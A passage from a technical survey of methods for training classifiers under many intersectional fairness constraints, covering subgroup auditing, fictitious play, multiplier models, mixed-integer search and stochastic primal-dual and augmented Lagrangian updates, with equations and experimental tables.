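Linear thresholds define infinitely many groups, but on a finite dataset, rules that select the same people define the same group. For example, $n$ people of different ages form only $n+1$ distinct groups of the type "older than $t$". More generally, Sauer's lemma limits the number of distinct groups to the order of $n^d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can split in every possible way. The constrained problem over randomised classifiers is then a finite linear program, and strong duality holds. But there can still be too many groups to list. For linear thresholds on 18 attributes, $d$ is 19, and with 1,994 records $n^d$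 is about $10^{63}$.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, and an auditor tries to guess each decision from group membership alone, guessing "rejected" for members of $g$ and "accepted" for everyone else. If the group's acceptance rate is $r_g$, the share of correct guesses is

$$\tfrac12 + 2P(g)\left(\tfrac12 - r_g\right).$$

The second term is twice the size-weighted violation, so the most disadvantaged group is the one whose membership best predicts rejection. In the earlier example of 400 people, black women are a quarter of the population and none are accepted. The auditor guesses correctly for 75% of people, which matches the formula's value of $0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

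Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class of groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of that class, up to constant factors. Agnostic learning means finding the best rule in a class when no rule fits the data perfectly. The weak version requires only a rule that does better than guessing. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for conjunctions and linear thresholds, so auditing is too. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the auditing problem for some populations.

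Some audits are still practical despite this result. With three binary attributes, a computer can check all 26 groups, and ordinary learning software often works well on problems that are hard in the worst case. But no fast auditor can be guaranteed to work on all data, so one that reports nothing may have missed a violation. When an auditor does report a group, anyone can confirm the violation by counting.

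Hsu and colleagues show that assuming the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution makes auditing easier for only some classes of linear-threshold groups. If every group's boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, so that each group contains half the population, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the worst violation to within any fixed accuracy. If the boundaries can be anywhere, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nontrivial audit, provided that Learning With Errors, a cryptographic problem based on noisy linear equations, is hard.

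Huang and Juba (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that even the centred case becomes hard if the required accuracy tightens slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$, where $d$ is now the number of attributes. These results describe what happens as attributes are added, so they do not show whether an audit with 18 attributes is feasible. The positive result also has limited practical use, because attributes such as race and sex are not Gaussian.

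### Training against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues turn the search for the worst group into a training method by letting a learner play against an auditor. The inputs are the training data, the tolerance $\gamma$, a cap $C$ on the sum of the multipliers, and learning software for both players. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest Lagrangian at the average of the auditor's past multipliers. This is a weighted classification problem, as in the reduction.
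2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation under an even mixture of the classifiers from earlier rounds.
3. If the violation exceeds $\gamma$, the auditor sets the multiplier on that constraint to $C$ and all others to zero for this round. Otherwise it sets every multiplier to zero.

The output is an even mixture of all the classifiers. Each round gives at most one new group a positive multiplier, so after 1,000 rounds the program needs to store at most 1,000 groups, however many exist.

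The auditor's search is also a weighted classification problem. To find a group whose acceptance rate is too low, the auditor gives each person a score equal to the overall rate minus that person's chance of acceptance. The sum of these scores over a group, divided by $n$, is the group's size-weighted shortfall. The auditor therefore looks for the rule that selects the group with the highest total score. A second search with the signs reversed finds groups whose rate is too high.

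Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play, because each player responds to the other's whole history as if it were a fixed strategy. With exact searches it converges to a saddle point, but only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues also give a version that provably finishes in polynomial time. In that version, the learner adds random noise to the costs before training and repeats this many times per round to approximate a distribution over classifiers. For accuracy $\nu$ and failure probability $q$, the algorithm runs for

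$$\frac{4\sqrt n\,\ln(2/q)}{\nu^4}$$

rounds. With 1,994 records and both parameters at 0.05, that is about 105 million rounds. The experiments use fictitious play instead, which trains one classifier per round.

They also replace the exact searches with linear regression, which has no guarantee, and set $C$ to 10. With this $C$, the theorem's bound on violations would be at least $\gamma + 0.1$ even if the searches were exact. The unconstrained model in the main experiment had a violation of only about 0.026, so the bound is not useful there, and the case for the method in practice depends on its measured results.

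An auditor can also help with multicalibration, a related requirement on predicted probabilities. For example, in each group, about 70% of the members who receive a score of 0.7 should have the true label 1.

### What the auditor achieved in experiments

Kearns and colleagues first tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The models predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime, with limits on false positive rates for groups defined by linear threshold functions of 18 attributes, mostly about race. Most runs had roughly converged after 8,000 rounds. The models ranged from an error of about 0.12 with a fairness violation of 0.025 to an error of about 0.21 with no violation. Predicting low crime everywhere gives an error of 0.30.

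The follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tests the method on four datasets and compares it with a version of the reduction that constrains each protected attribute separately.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did training converge? | Were separate limits enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | No |
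| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Yes | Nearly |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less clearly | No |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Not after about 180,000 rounds | No |

On Communities and Crime, reducing the violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005 raised the error from 0.12 to 0.16. Given the earlier result, removing the last 0.005 appears to raise the error about as much as removing the first 0.021. On the Student data, the method eliminated the violation it could detect and raised the error by 2 points. Separate limits left a violation of at least 0.002 and raised the error by more than 3 points.

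A few models trained with separate limits were slightly better on both error and subgroup violation than anything the subgroup method found. This could not happen if the searches were exact, so it suggests that the heuristics sometimes fail. Even when training did not converge, it produced many models with different combinations of error and violation, and a user could choose among the best.

The heuristic auditor may also miss violations, which would make the final models look fairer than they are. Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime using only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, so that they could test a grid of 400 threshold rules one by one. At the start, 61% of these groups had a violation above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, the largest violation was below 0.0028. This is good evidence for two attributes, but a grid this fine is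 impossible with 18. Both papers also report results only on the training data, which measure how well the optimisation works but not how fair the models are to new people.

### Predicting the multipliers

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, avoid searching for the worst group. They describe each constraint $j$ by a vector of features $z_j$, such as the attribute values that define its group, and train a second model $\lambda_\phi$ that turns this description into a multiplier. The Lagrangian becomes

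$$\tilde L(\theta,\phi) = F(\theta) + \sum_j \lambda_\phi(z_j)\,c_j(\theta).$$

The inputs are the training data, a way to generate group descriptions, and the two models. The program repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random and compute its violation.
2. Take a gradient step on the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower the Lagrangian for that group.
3. Take a gradient step on the multiplier model's parameters $\phi$ to raise it.

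The output is either the final classifier or, to match the theory, a random mixture of the classifiers produced during training. The memory needed depends on the size of the multiplier model, not on the number of groups.

In exchange, the method no longer guarantees that every constraint holds. Suppose two groups share one multiplier. Their part of the Lagrangian is $\lambda(c_1 + c_2)$, which is zero if one group exceeds its limit by 0.05 and the other has slack of 0.05. Raising $\lambda$ does not help the first group, so training enforces only the average of the two constraints. If the multipliers are a linear function of non-negative features, the method enforces one weighted average of the constraints per parameter. A neural network can distinguish more groups, but it is harder to work out which combinations of constraints the method enforces.

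Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, at an approximate saddle point, the classifier's loss is close to the best achievable under all the constraints. However, their theorem bounds only the violations that the multiplier model is flexible enough to penalise. With a single shared multiplier, it bounds only the average violation. To bound the largest violation, the model must be able to put a high multiplier on any one group, which is unlikely when there are millions of groups.

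The experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, with groups defined by three thresholds, for example communities that are at least 20% black, 10% Hispanic and 10% Asian. Excluding groups with less than 1% of the data left 535. The constraints allowed each group's error to exceed the overall error by at most 0.01. The table shows the violation at the 95th percentile, so about 27 groups do worse than that figure. A negative violation means the constraint is met with room to spare.

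| Multiplier model | Training error | Training violation | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconstrained) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| One shared multiplier | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Network, 2 hidden layers | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
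| Fictitious play, exhaustive auditor | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The largest network did about as well as fictitious play with an auditor that checked every group, and the differences are within the noise. The simpler multiplier models reduced violations on the training data but not on the test data, where the linear model's violation was higher than with no constraints. The larger networks reduced test violations, but test error rose from 0.15 to more than 0.20.

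A program could easily store a separate multiplier for each of the 535 groups, so this experiment tests how good the approximation is, not how well it scales. Another experiment, which uses the Adult data with unreliable records of race, has far more constraints. It sets a limit for every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with known error rates, and the number of such assignments can grow exponentially with the number of people. At the highest noise level, the method satisfied the limits for the true groups on average, with a test error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for two earlier methods.

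### Adding constraints only when a group violates them

Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers divide the possibilities into branches and discard any branch that provably cannot contain a better solution. If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best one. These problems are hard in general, but according to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have together made solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

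To search over conjunctions, let $u_j$ be 1 if condition $j$, such as "is a woman", is part of the group's definition and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to the group. Two kinds of inequality connect them:

$$s_i \le 1-u_j \ \text{ for each condition } j \text{ that person } i \text{ fails}, \qquad s_i \ge 1-\sum_{j\,:\,i \text{ fails } j}u_j.$$

The group contains exactly the people who meet every chosen condition. The size-weighted gap is linear in the $s_i$, apart from its sign, so the solver can maximise it without listing the groups.

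Training combines this search with a second integer program that represents the classifier. The inputs are the data, $\gamma$, a model family that integer variables can describe, and a time limit. The program starts without any fairness constraints and runs this loop:

1. The solver proposes a classifier that satisfies all the constraints added so far.
2. The group search looks for a group whose violation exceeds $\gamma$.
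3. If it finds one, the program adds that group's constraint, which rules out the proposed classifier, and returns to step 1.
4. If there is no such group, the classifier is feasible, and the solver continues to look for a more accurate one until it proves there is none or runs out of time.

The output is the most accurate classifier that passed the search. Optimisers call the added inequalities "lazy constraints". In the experiments, linear classifiers were trained on 10,000 people from each of five census datasets, with time limits of four hours overall and five minutes for each group search. The tolerance on false positive rates was 0.005 for the Mobility data and 0.01 for the others.

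| Dataset | Protected attributes | Possible conjunctions | Average constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel Time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public Coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

No run added more than 47 constraints, even with linear-threshold groups. Accuracy was modestly lower than with unconstrained training, and violations on test data were mostly below 1.5 times the tolerance. On Public Coverage, GerryFair, the published software for fictitious play, had lower accuracy and exceeded the tolerance on its training data.

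On samples of 50,000 people, the group search also found linear-threshold groups with notably larger violations than those GerryFair's regression-based auditor found, though it ran out of time before proving that these were the worst. The search had an advantage because it sometimes started from GerryFair's group, but the improvement still shows that GerryFair's auditor had stopped too early. For conjunctions, ten minutes was enough to find the worst group. On the full datasets, the search usually came within 2% of its final value in a few minutes, though on Employment, with 378,817 people, it took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

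A solver's report that no violating group exists is stronger evidence than a heuristic's failure to find one, but it is not always proof. A search that reaches its five-minute limit does not prove that no such group exists, and Hsu and colleagues warn that rounding errors and the shortcuts that make commercial solvers fast can cause them to wrongly report that no solution exists. Training is also limited to simple models, and a rule set with only three terms already exceeded the four-hour limit. Němeček and colleagues suggest combining their group search with other training methods, including gradient-based ones.

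### Do only a few constraints bind?

All these methods are most useful if only a few constraints determine the solution. Complementary slackness does not ensure this, although it is often given as the reason to expect it. It guarantees only that a constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero, and does not limit how many constraints can bind.

For a simple convex model, there is such a limit. If the loss and constraints are convex and differentiable and Slater's condition holds, the optimal model satisfies

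$$-\nabla F(\theta^*) = \sum_j \lambda_j^*\nabla c_j(\theta^*).$$

If the model has $p$ parameters, each gradient has $p$ entries. By Carathéodory's theorem, any non-negative combination of such vectors equals a non-negative combination of at most $p$ of them. So at most $p$ constraints need positive multipliers, and dropping the others leaves the model optimal. For a linear model with 122 features and an intercept, 123 constraints are enough, whether there are a thousand groups or 56 million.

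The limit becomes useless as models get more flexible. Suppose a lender can set a separate acceptance rate for each of the 1,024 equal-sized cells formed by combining ten binary attributes. Without constraints, it would set rates far below average for every cell of women and far above average for every cell of men. If every group's rate must be within 5 points of the overall rate, each cell of women ends up exactly 5 points below it and each cell of men exactly 5 points above. A larger group's rate is an average over its cells, so all 39,366 groups that contain only women or only men, two-thirds of all the groups, are at the edge of the tolerance. Most of these constraints are redundant, but producing the lender's rates still generally takes about a thousand positive multipliers.

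Without convexity, dropping a constraint can change the best solution even if that solution satisfies the constraint with slack. In the earlier example with two classifiers, only $h_2$ is feasible, and it has slack of 0.2, but dropping the constraint makes $h_1$ the best choice. A lender that trains a single deterministic classifier therefore can't discard a constraint just because the current model meets it easily.

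The small number of constraints in the mixed-integer experiments is the best evidence that a few can be enough in practice. However, the models were linear, and the size-weighting is much of the reason so few were needed. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group cannot violate its limit unless its members with the true label 0 make up more than 1% of the sample, which excludes most of the 56 million groups. Limits that protect small groups as strongly as large ones would probably require many more constraints. Some runs may also have added few constraints because the solver was slow to find candidate classifiers.

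Sampling noise also affects which constraints bind. If a classifier's true acceptance rate is 50% in each of 1,000 separate groups of 100 people, and the tolerance is 10 points, about 35 groups will exceed the limit by chance, and a new sample will produce a different 35. The multiplier-model experiment shows a similar problem on real data. With the largest network, at least 95% of the groups had slack of about 0.02 or more in training, but on the test data one group in twenty exceeded its limit by about 0.05 or more. A lender that retrains on new data should therefore search all the groups again rather than reuse the short list of constraints from the last run.

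## Stochastic primal-dual methods

The reduction and fictitious play train a complete classifier every time the multipliers change. A stochastic primal-dual method instead alternates between one small step on the model, using a minibatch, and one small step on the multipliers. When there are few constraints, fair training then takes little more computation than ordinary training.

### The two updates

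With step sizes $\alpha$ for the model and $\beta$ for the multipliers, the updates are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta\big(\theta_t - \alpha g_t\big), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \Pi_\Lambda\big(\lambda_t + \beta\,\hat c(\theta_t)\big).$$

Here $g_t$ is a minibatch estimate of a subgradient of the Lagrangian in $\theta$, and $\hat c(\theta_t)$ is the vector of estimated violations. The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. $\Theta$ is the set of permitted parameters, and $\Lambda$ is the set of non-negative multiplier vectors whose entries sum to at most $R$. The second update needs no differentiation, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_j$ is $c_j$. The multiplier on a violated constraint rises, and the multiplier on a constraint with slack falls until it reaches zero.

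In dual ascent, the lender with four cells and three limits responds to each set of multipliers with the best acceptance rates for those multipliers. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first steps are as follows.

| | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | $\lambda_C$ | A violation | B violation | Cell violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After step 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
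| After step 2 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Solution | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The B multiplier has already passed its final value of 0.05 and will have to fall as the cell multiplier rises. This adjustment is slow because the groups overlap. Raising the cell multiplier has much the same effect as raising the other two, so the violations contain little information about how to divide the total among the three. With only the A and B limits, a step size of 0.5 would reach the optimal multipliers immediately. With all three limits, no fixed step size shrinks the slowest part of the error by more than 18% per step, and step sizes above about 0.63 make the multipliers swing ever more widely.

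### How fast the averages converge

In the full method the model also moves in small, noisy steps, but its average still converges if the loss and constraints are convex. Let $D_\theta$ be the largest distance between two points in $\Theta$, and let $G_\theta^2$ bound the expected squared length of $g_t$. Projection never increases the distance to an allowed point $\theta$, so

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\theta\|^2 - 2\alpha\, g_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta) + \alpha^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

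Solving for the middle term and averaging over $T$ steps makes the distances cancel, except for the first and the last. By convexity, the middle term is, on average, at least the difference between two values of the Lagrangian, which gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[L(\theta_t,\lambda_t)-L(\theta,\lambda_t)\big] \le \frac{D_\theta^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G_\theta^2}{2}$$

in expectation. The multipliers satisfy the same inequality with the sign of $L$ reversed and constants $D_\lambda$ and $G_\lambda$. Adding the two removes $L(\theta_t,\lambda_t)$. Because $L$ is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $\lambda$, the averages $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\lambda$ then satisfy

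$$L(\bar\theta,\lambda)-L(\theta,\bar\lambda) \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{D_\theta G_\theta + D_\lambda G_\lambda}{\sqrt T},$$

with step sizes $\alpha = D_\theta/(G_\theta\sqrt T)$ and $\beta = D_\lambda/(G_\lambda\sqrt T)$. Halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

A small gap also limits the violation, much as in the earlier bound from Cotter and colleagues, but with the optimal multipliers in place of the algorithm's average ones. Let $v$ be the largest violation of $\bar\theta$, and let $S$ be the sum of the optimal multipliers. Choose the optimal model for $\theta$, and for $\lambda$ put the full $R$ on the most violated constraint. Then $F(\bar\theta)+Rv \le F^*+\epsilon$. Strong duality gives $F^* \le F(\bar\theta)+Sv$, since the optimal multipliers charge at most $Sv$ for violations of at most $v$. Combining the two,

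$$v \le \frac{\epsilon}{R-S}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero instead shows that the loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the optimum.

Raising $R$ has limited value because larger multipliers lengthen the steps and the gap grows roughly in proportion to $R$. Once $R$ is well above $S$, doubling it hardly improves the bound on the violation but nearly doubles the bound on the excess loss.

These inequalities hold in expectation for a comparison point fixed in advance, but the most violated constraint depends on the run. *Random constraint sampling and duality for convex optimization* (Haskell and Yu, 2016) covers this case with a concentration inequality, which adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log(m)/T}$ for $m$ constraints. The number of constraints also affects the bound through $G_\lambda$. If each violation can be as large as 1, the vector of violations can have Euclidean norm $\sqrt m$,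 so the number of steps in the bound can grow in proportion to $m$. A stochastic method can also use the multiplicative update from the reductions approach, for which the dependence on $m$ is only logarithmic.

### Sampling the constraints

Each model update still requires the gradients of all constraints with positive multipliers. Haskell and Yu avoid this by drawing one constraint per step, with probability proportional to its multiplier. With multipliers of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the probabilities are 40%, 20% and 40%. The gradient of the chosen constraint, multiplied by 0.25 (the sum of the multipliers), is an unbiased estimate of the weighted sum of the constraint gradients.

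The method updates only the chosen constraint's multiplier, and divides the measured violation by the probability of choosing that constraint so that the update is correct on average. A constraint with a probability of one in 1,000 therefore takes a step 1,000 times as long when it is chosen. A multiplier that falls to zero stays there, because the method never draws that constraint again, even if a later model violates it. Giving every constraint a small minimum probability would fix this.

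Xu (2018), in *Primal-Dual Stochastic Gradient Method for Convex Programs with Many Functional Constraints*, draws each constraint with equal probability instead. If the draw selects constraint $j$, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi_\Theta\big(\theta-\alpha\big(g_F+[\lambda_j+\rho c_j(\theta)]_+\nabla c_j(\theta)\big)\big),$$
$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j+\beta\max\big(c_j(\theta),\,-\lambda_j/\rho\big),$$

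where both right-hand sides use the old $\theta$. The vector $g_F$ is a minibatch gradient of the loss, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The coefficient $\rho$, which is at least $\beta$, adds a penalty on the squared violation. All other multipliers stay as they are.

For convex problems, the averaged model's loss and violations still converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ steps. Xu also proves that the multipliers stay bounded in expectation, so the method needs no cap $R$.

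However, the theorem bounds the average violation over all constraints. With 1,000 constraints, one group could exceed its limit by 10 percentage points even if the average violation is 0.0001. The constants in the bound also grow with the number of constraints. Even with the best choice of $\alpha$, the number of steps needed for a given average violation grows at least in proportion to $m$. Each step takes little computation, but training may need many more steps.

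Xu gives two reasons to keep the constraints separate, even though the theorem controls only an average. A single constraint requiring the average of all the positive violations to be zero would need only one multiplier, but no model can satisfy it with slack, so Slater's condition fails. The average is also inside a non-linear function, which makes unbiased gradients hard to obtain.

The main difficulty for fairness is that the method needs the exact value of $c_j(\theta)$ at every step. For a group of 500,000 women, this means running the model on all of them. Running it on an intersection with 200 members takes less work than a minibatch of 256, but the intersection's constraint usually also contains the overall rate, which depends on everyone. A practical method therefore has to estimate at least part of the constraint from a sample.

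### Small groups in minibatches

A group that makes up 0.1% of the data is absent from about 77% of random batches of 256 people. When it does appear, it usually has only one member in the batch, so its measured approval rate is 0% or 100%. Dividing the number of approved members in the batch by the expected number of members, 0.256, gives an estimate that is correct on average, but if the true rate is 50%, its standard deviation is 140 percentage points.

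A multiplier adds up many such measurements, so some of the noise cancels, but not all of it, because the multiplier cannot fall below zero. Suppose the group's rate may be at most 5 points below the overall rate, and the two are in fact equal. The limit has slack, so the right multiplier is zero. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a fixed model, the noise alone keeps the multiplier at an average of nearly 0.2, about twice what the cell limit needed in the lender's problem. The model then favours the group even though the limit is already met. Dividing $\beta$ by ten divides this error by about ten, but the multiplier also takes ten times as long to respond to a real violation.

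Better measurements avoid this tradeoff. The table compares the main options for the same group.

| Measurement | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Random batch of 256 | 140 |
| Running average of such batches, keeping 99% of the old value at each step | 10 |
| Random batch of 100,000 | 7 |
| 256 people drawn from the group itself | 3 |

Drawing people by group, called stratified sampling, is the most efficient. Kliachkin and colleagues estimate their constraints from an equal number of people in each group, which is easy because they constrain only two or five disjoint groups. With the 59,048 groups from ten binary attributes, drawing ten people per group would take 590,480 draws per step. Drawing one person from each of the 1,024 full intersections, and weighting each person by the size of their intersection, gives an unbiased estimate for every group at once. The estimate for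 women then uses 512 people, but the estimate for each full intersection uses only one. With very many groups, it is better to sample a constraint first and then draw people from the group it covers.

A running average needs no special sampling, but it lags. At 99%, it mostly describes the models of the last 100 steps or so. A variance-reduced estimate corrects for the model's movement:

$$d_{t+1} = \hat c(\theta_{t+1};\zeta)+(1-a)\big(d_t-\hat c(\theta_t;\zeta)\big).$$

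The method evaluates both the new and the old model on the new batch $\zeta$ and shifts the old estimate $d_t$ by the measured difference between them. The parameter $a$ is the weight on fresh data. *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* (2026) quantifies the benefit for switching methods with a convex constraint. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, methods that draw a large batch at each step need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples in total, while running estimates of this type need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ thus multiplies the number of samples by 8 rather than 16.

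Large batches take less computation when used only to update the multipliers, because those updates require predictions but no gradients. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) updates the model on every minibatch but the multipliers only once per epoch, a full pass through the data. This removes sampling noise from the multiplier updates but not from the model updates.

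Tran and colleagues also bound how much the fairness part of a model step can change if one person moves to a different group. The bound is proportional to $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group in the batch. It is therefore 100 times as large when that group has two members as when it has 101, and it is infinite when the group has only one. They use the bound to decide how much noise to add for privacy, but it also applies to the reliability of training, because a single member of a small group with a large multiplier can dominate the step.

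### Lag and oscillation

Even without noise, the model and the multipliers can oscillate. A multiplier is a running total of past violations. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that a long period of violation leaves the multiplier large, so it keeps pushing the model even after the constraint is satisfied. The model then overshoots, the multiplier falls too far, and the violation returns.

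The simplest example is minimising $-w$ subject to $w=0$. The Lagrangian is $-w+\lambda w$, and the solution is $w=0$ with $\lambda=1$. Starting from $w=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 make the pair spiral outward around the solution. After 100 steps, $w$ is −0.70, further from zero than at the start, but its average over the run is −0.04.

Each step adds $\beta c_j(\theta_t)$ to the multiplier, so if the multiplier starts at zero and the cap $R$ never binds, the average violation over $T$ steps is at most $\lambda_{T,j}/(\beta T)$. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, this average is small after enough steps, even if the model oscillates. With convex constraints, the averaged parameters satisfy the same bound. Without convexity, the lender would need to use a random mixture of the past models.

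It also helps to update the multipliers first and use their new values in the model step. Sohrabi and colleagues note that this alternating order keeps the iterates bounded in games like the example, where simultaneous updates diverge, and it requires no extra evaluations.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An augmented Lagrangian damps the oscillation itself by adding a penalty on squared violations. For equality constraints it is

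$$L_\rho(\theta,\lambda) = F(\theta)+\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_jc_j(\theta)^2.$$

Without multipliers, the penalized objective in the example is $-w+\tfrac{\rho}{2}w^2$. Its minimum is at $w=1/\rho$, so the violation vanishes only as $\rho$ goes to infinity. A large $\rho$ makes the function very steep in some directions, which requires tiny steps. With a multiplier, a fixed $\rho$ leads to the exact solution. The next table gives the distance from the solution in this example after 100 steps, starting from a distance of 0.5.

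| Penalty coefficient $\rho$ | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.019 |

At $\rho = 10$, the penalty keeps $w$ so close to zero that the multiplier, which changes only when $w$ is nonzero, approaches its correct value very slowly.

Fairness limits are usually inequalities, so a squared penalty should not punish slack. Xu's update uses the expression $[\lambda_j+\rho c_j]_+$, which is zero once a constraint has slack of at least $\lambda_j/\rho$. The software paper *humancompatible.train* (2025) lists two other solutions. The first replaces $c_j$ with $\max(c_j,0)$, which is simple, but the measured violation is then never negative, so the ordinary update can never lower the multiplier. The second writes the limit as $c_j(\theta)+s_j=0$ and updates the slack variable $s_j\ge0$ along with the model. This keeps the measurement linear in $c_j$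 and allows the multiplier to fall.

### Why a squared penalty needs two samples

The gradient of $\tfrac12c(\theta)^2$ is $c(\theta)\nabla c(\theta)$, a product of two averages. If we estimate both factors from the same minibatch, their errors are correlated, so their product is a biased estimate of the gradient.

Suppose half the members of a group have a score of $2w$ and the other half have a score of 0. The constraint requires a mean score of 1, so the solution is $w=1$. Measuring the violation on one random member gives $2w-1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average of the squares is smallest at $w=0.5$, where the mean score is only 0.5. Squaring each measurement separately penalises differences between members as well as the group's violation. If we instead estimate the violation $c$ from one random member and its gradient from another, drawn independently, the expected product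 is exactly $c\nabla c$, which is zero at $w=1$. Larger batches reduce the bias of using the same sample for both estimates but don't remove it, and the bias is largest for small groups because they have the fewest members in each batch.

SSL-ALM, the stochastic smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method, draws two samples for this reason. Kliachkin and colleagues apply it to fairness constraints with slack variables, so that $\theta$ below includes the slacks. Each iteration draws $\xi$ for the loss and independent samples $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ for the constraints, then computes

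$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\beta\,c(\theta,\zeta_1),$$
$$G = \nabla f(\theta,\xi)+\nabla c(\theta,\zeta_1)^\top\lambda+\rho\,\nabla c(\theta,\zeta_1)^\top c(\theta,\zeta_2)+\mu(\theta-z),$$
$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \Pi(\theta-\alpha G), \qquad z \leftarrow z+\tau(\theta-z).$$

The last term of $G$ pulls the parameters towards $z$, a slowly moving average of past parameters. If $\mu$ is large enough, the term makes the problem near $z$ convex even if the loss is not.

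A little of the bias remains in this version because the new $\lambda$ contains $\beta\,c(\theta,\zeta_1)$, and $G$ multiplies $\lambda$ by a gradient from the same sample. Using $\zeta_2$ in the first line would remove the correlation.

*Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu, 2025) introduced the method and proved that it finds a nearly stationary point from on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, with a fixed penalty and one sample per step. A stationary point is one where no small feasible change reduces the loss to first order. The proof requires linear constraints, though they may be averages that the method estimates from samples. It therefore covers covariance limits on a linear model, even with a non-convex loss, but not limits on the group losses of a neural network.

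In *Complexity of Single Loop Algorithms for Nonlinear Programming*, Alacaoglu and Wright (2023) prove a complexity bound of order $\varepsilon^{-5}$, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth non-linear constraints known only through samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about 32. Their method needs a penalty that grows during training, so it loses the main advantage of the augmented Lagrangian.

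### Multipliers as controllers

Engineers face the same lag when a thermostat responds to accumulated error, and their standard remedy is to respond to the current error as well. *SPPID* (2026) describes ordinary multiplier ascent as integral feedback, since it adds up past violations. A proportional-integral (PI) controller adds a second term:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t+\beta c_t+\kappa(c_t-c_{t-1}).$$

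If the violation is shrinking, the second term is negative and slows the rise of the multiplier before the model overshoots. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that ordinary momentum instead raises the multiplier more strongly when the violation is already shrinking.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for equality constraints this update produces the same sequence of models as an augmented Lagrangian with $\rho=\kappa$, if the starting values match. A model step on the augmented Lagrangian uses the effective multiplier $\lambda_t+\rho c_t$. If the method updates $\lambda$ after each model step, this multiplier changes between steps by $\beta c_t+\rho(c_t-c_{t-1})$, which is the controller's rule. So $\kappa$ has the same tradeoff as $\rho$ in the table above: too small a value gives too little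 damping, and too large a value slows progress. With inequality constraints, the two methods do not match step by step, but they converge locally to the same solutions.

The equivalence requires one model step per multiplier update, so it does not cover the common practice of updating multipliers once per epoch. For this reason, it does not apply to Sohrabi and colleagues' fairness experiment. They trained a small neural network on the Adult data, with constraints requiring equal positive prediction rates across ten groups, one for each combination of race and gender. Without the constraints, the largest violation was 20 percentage points.

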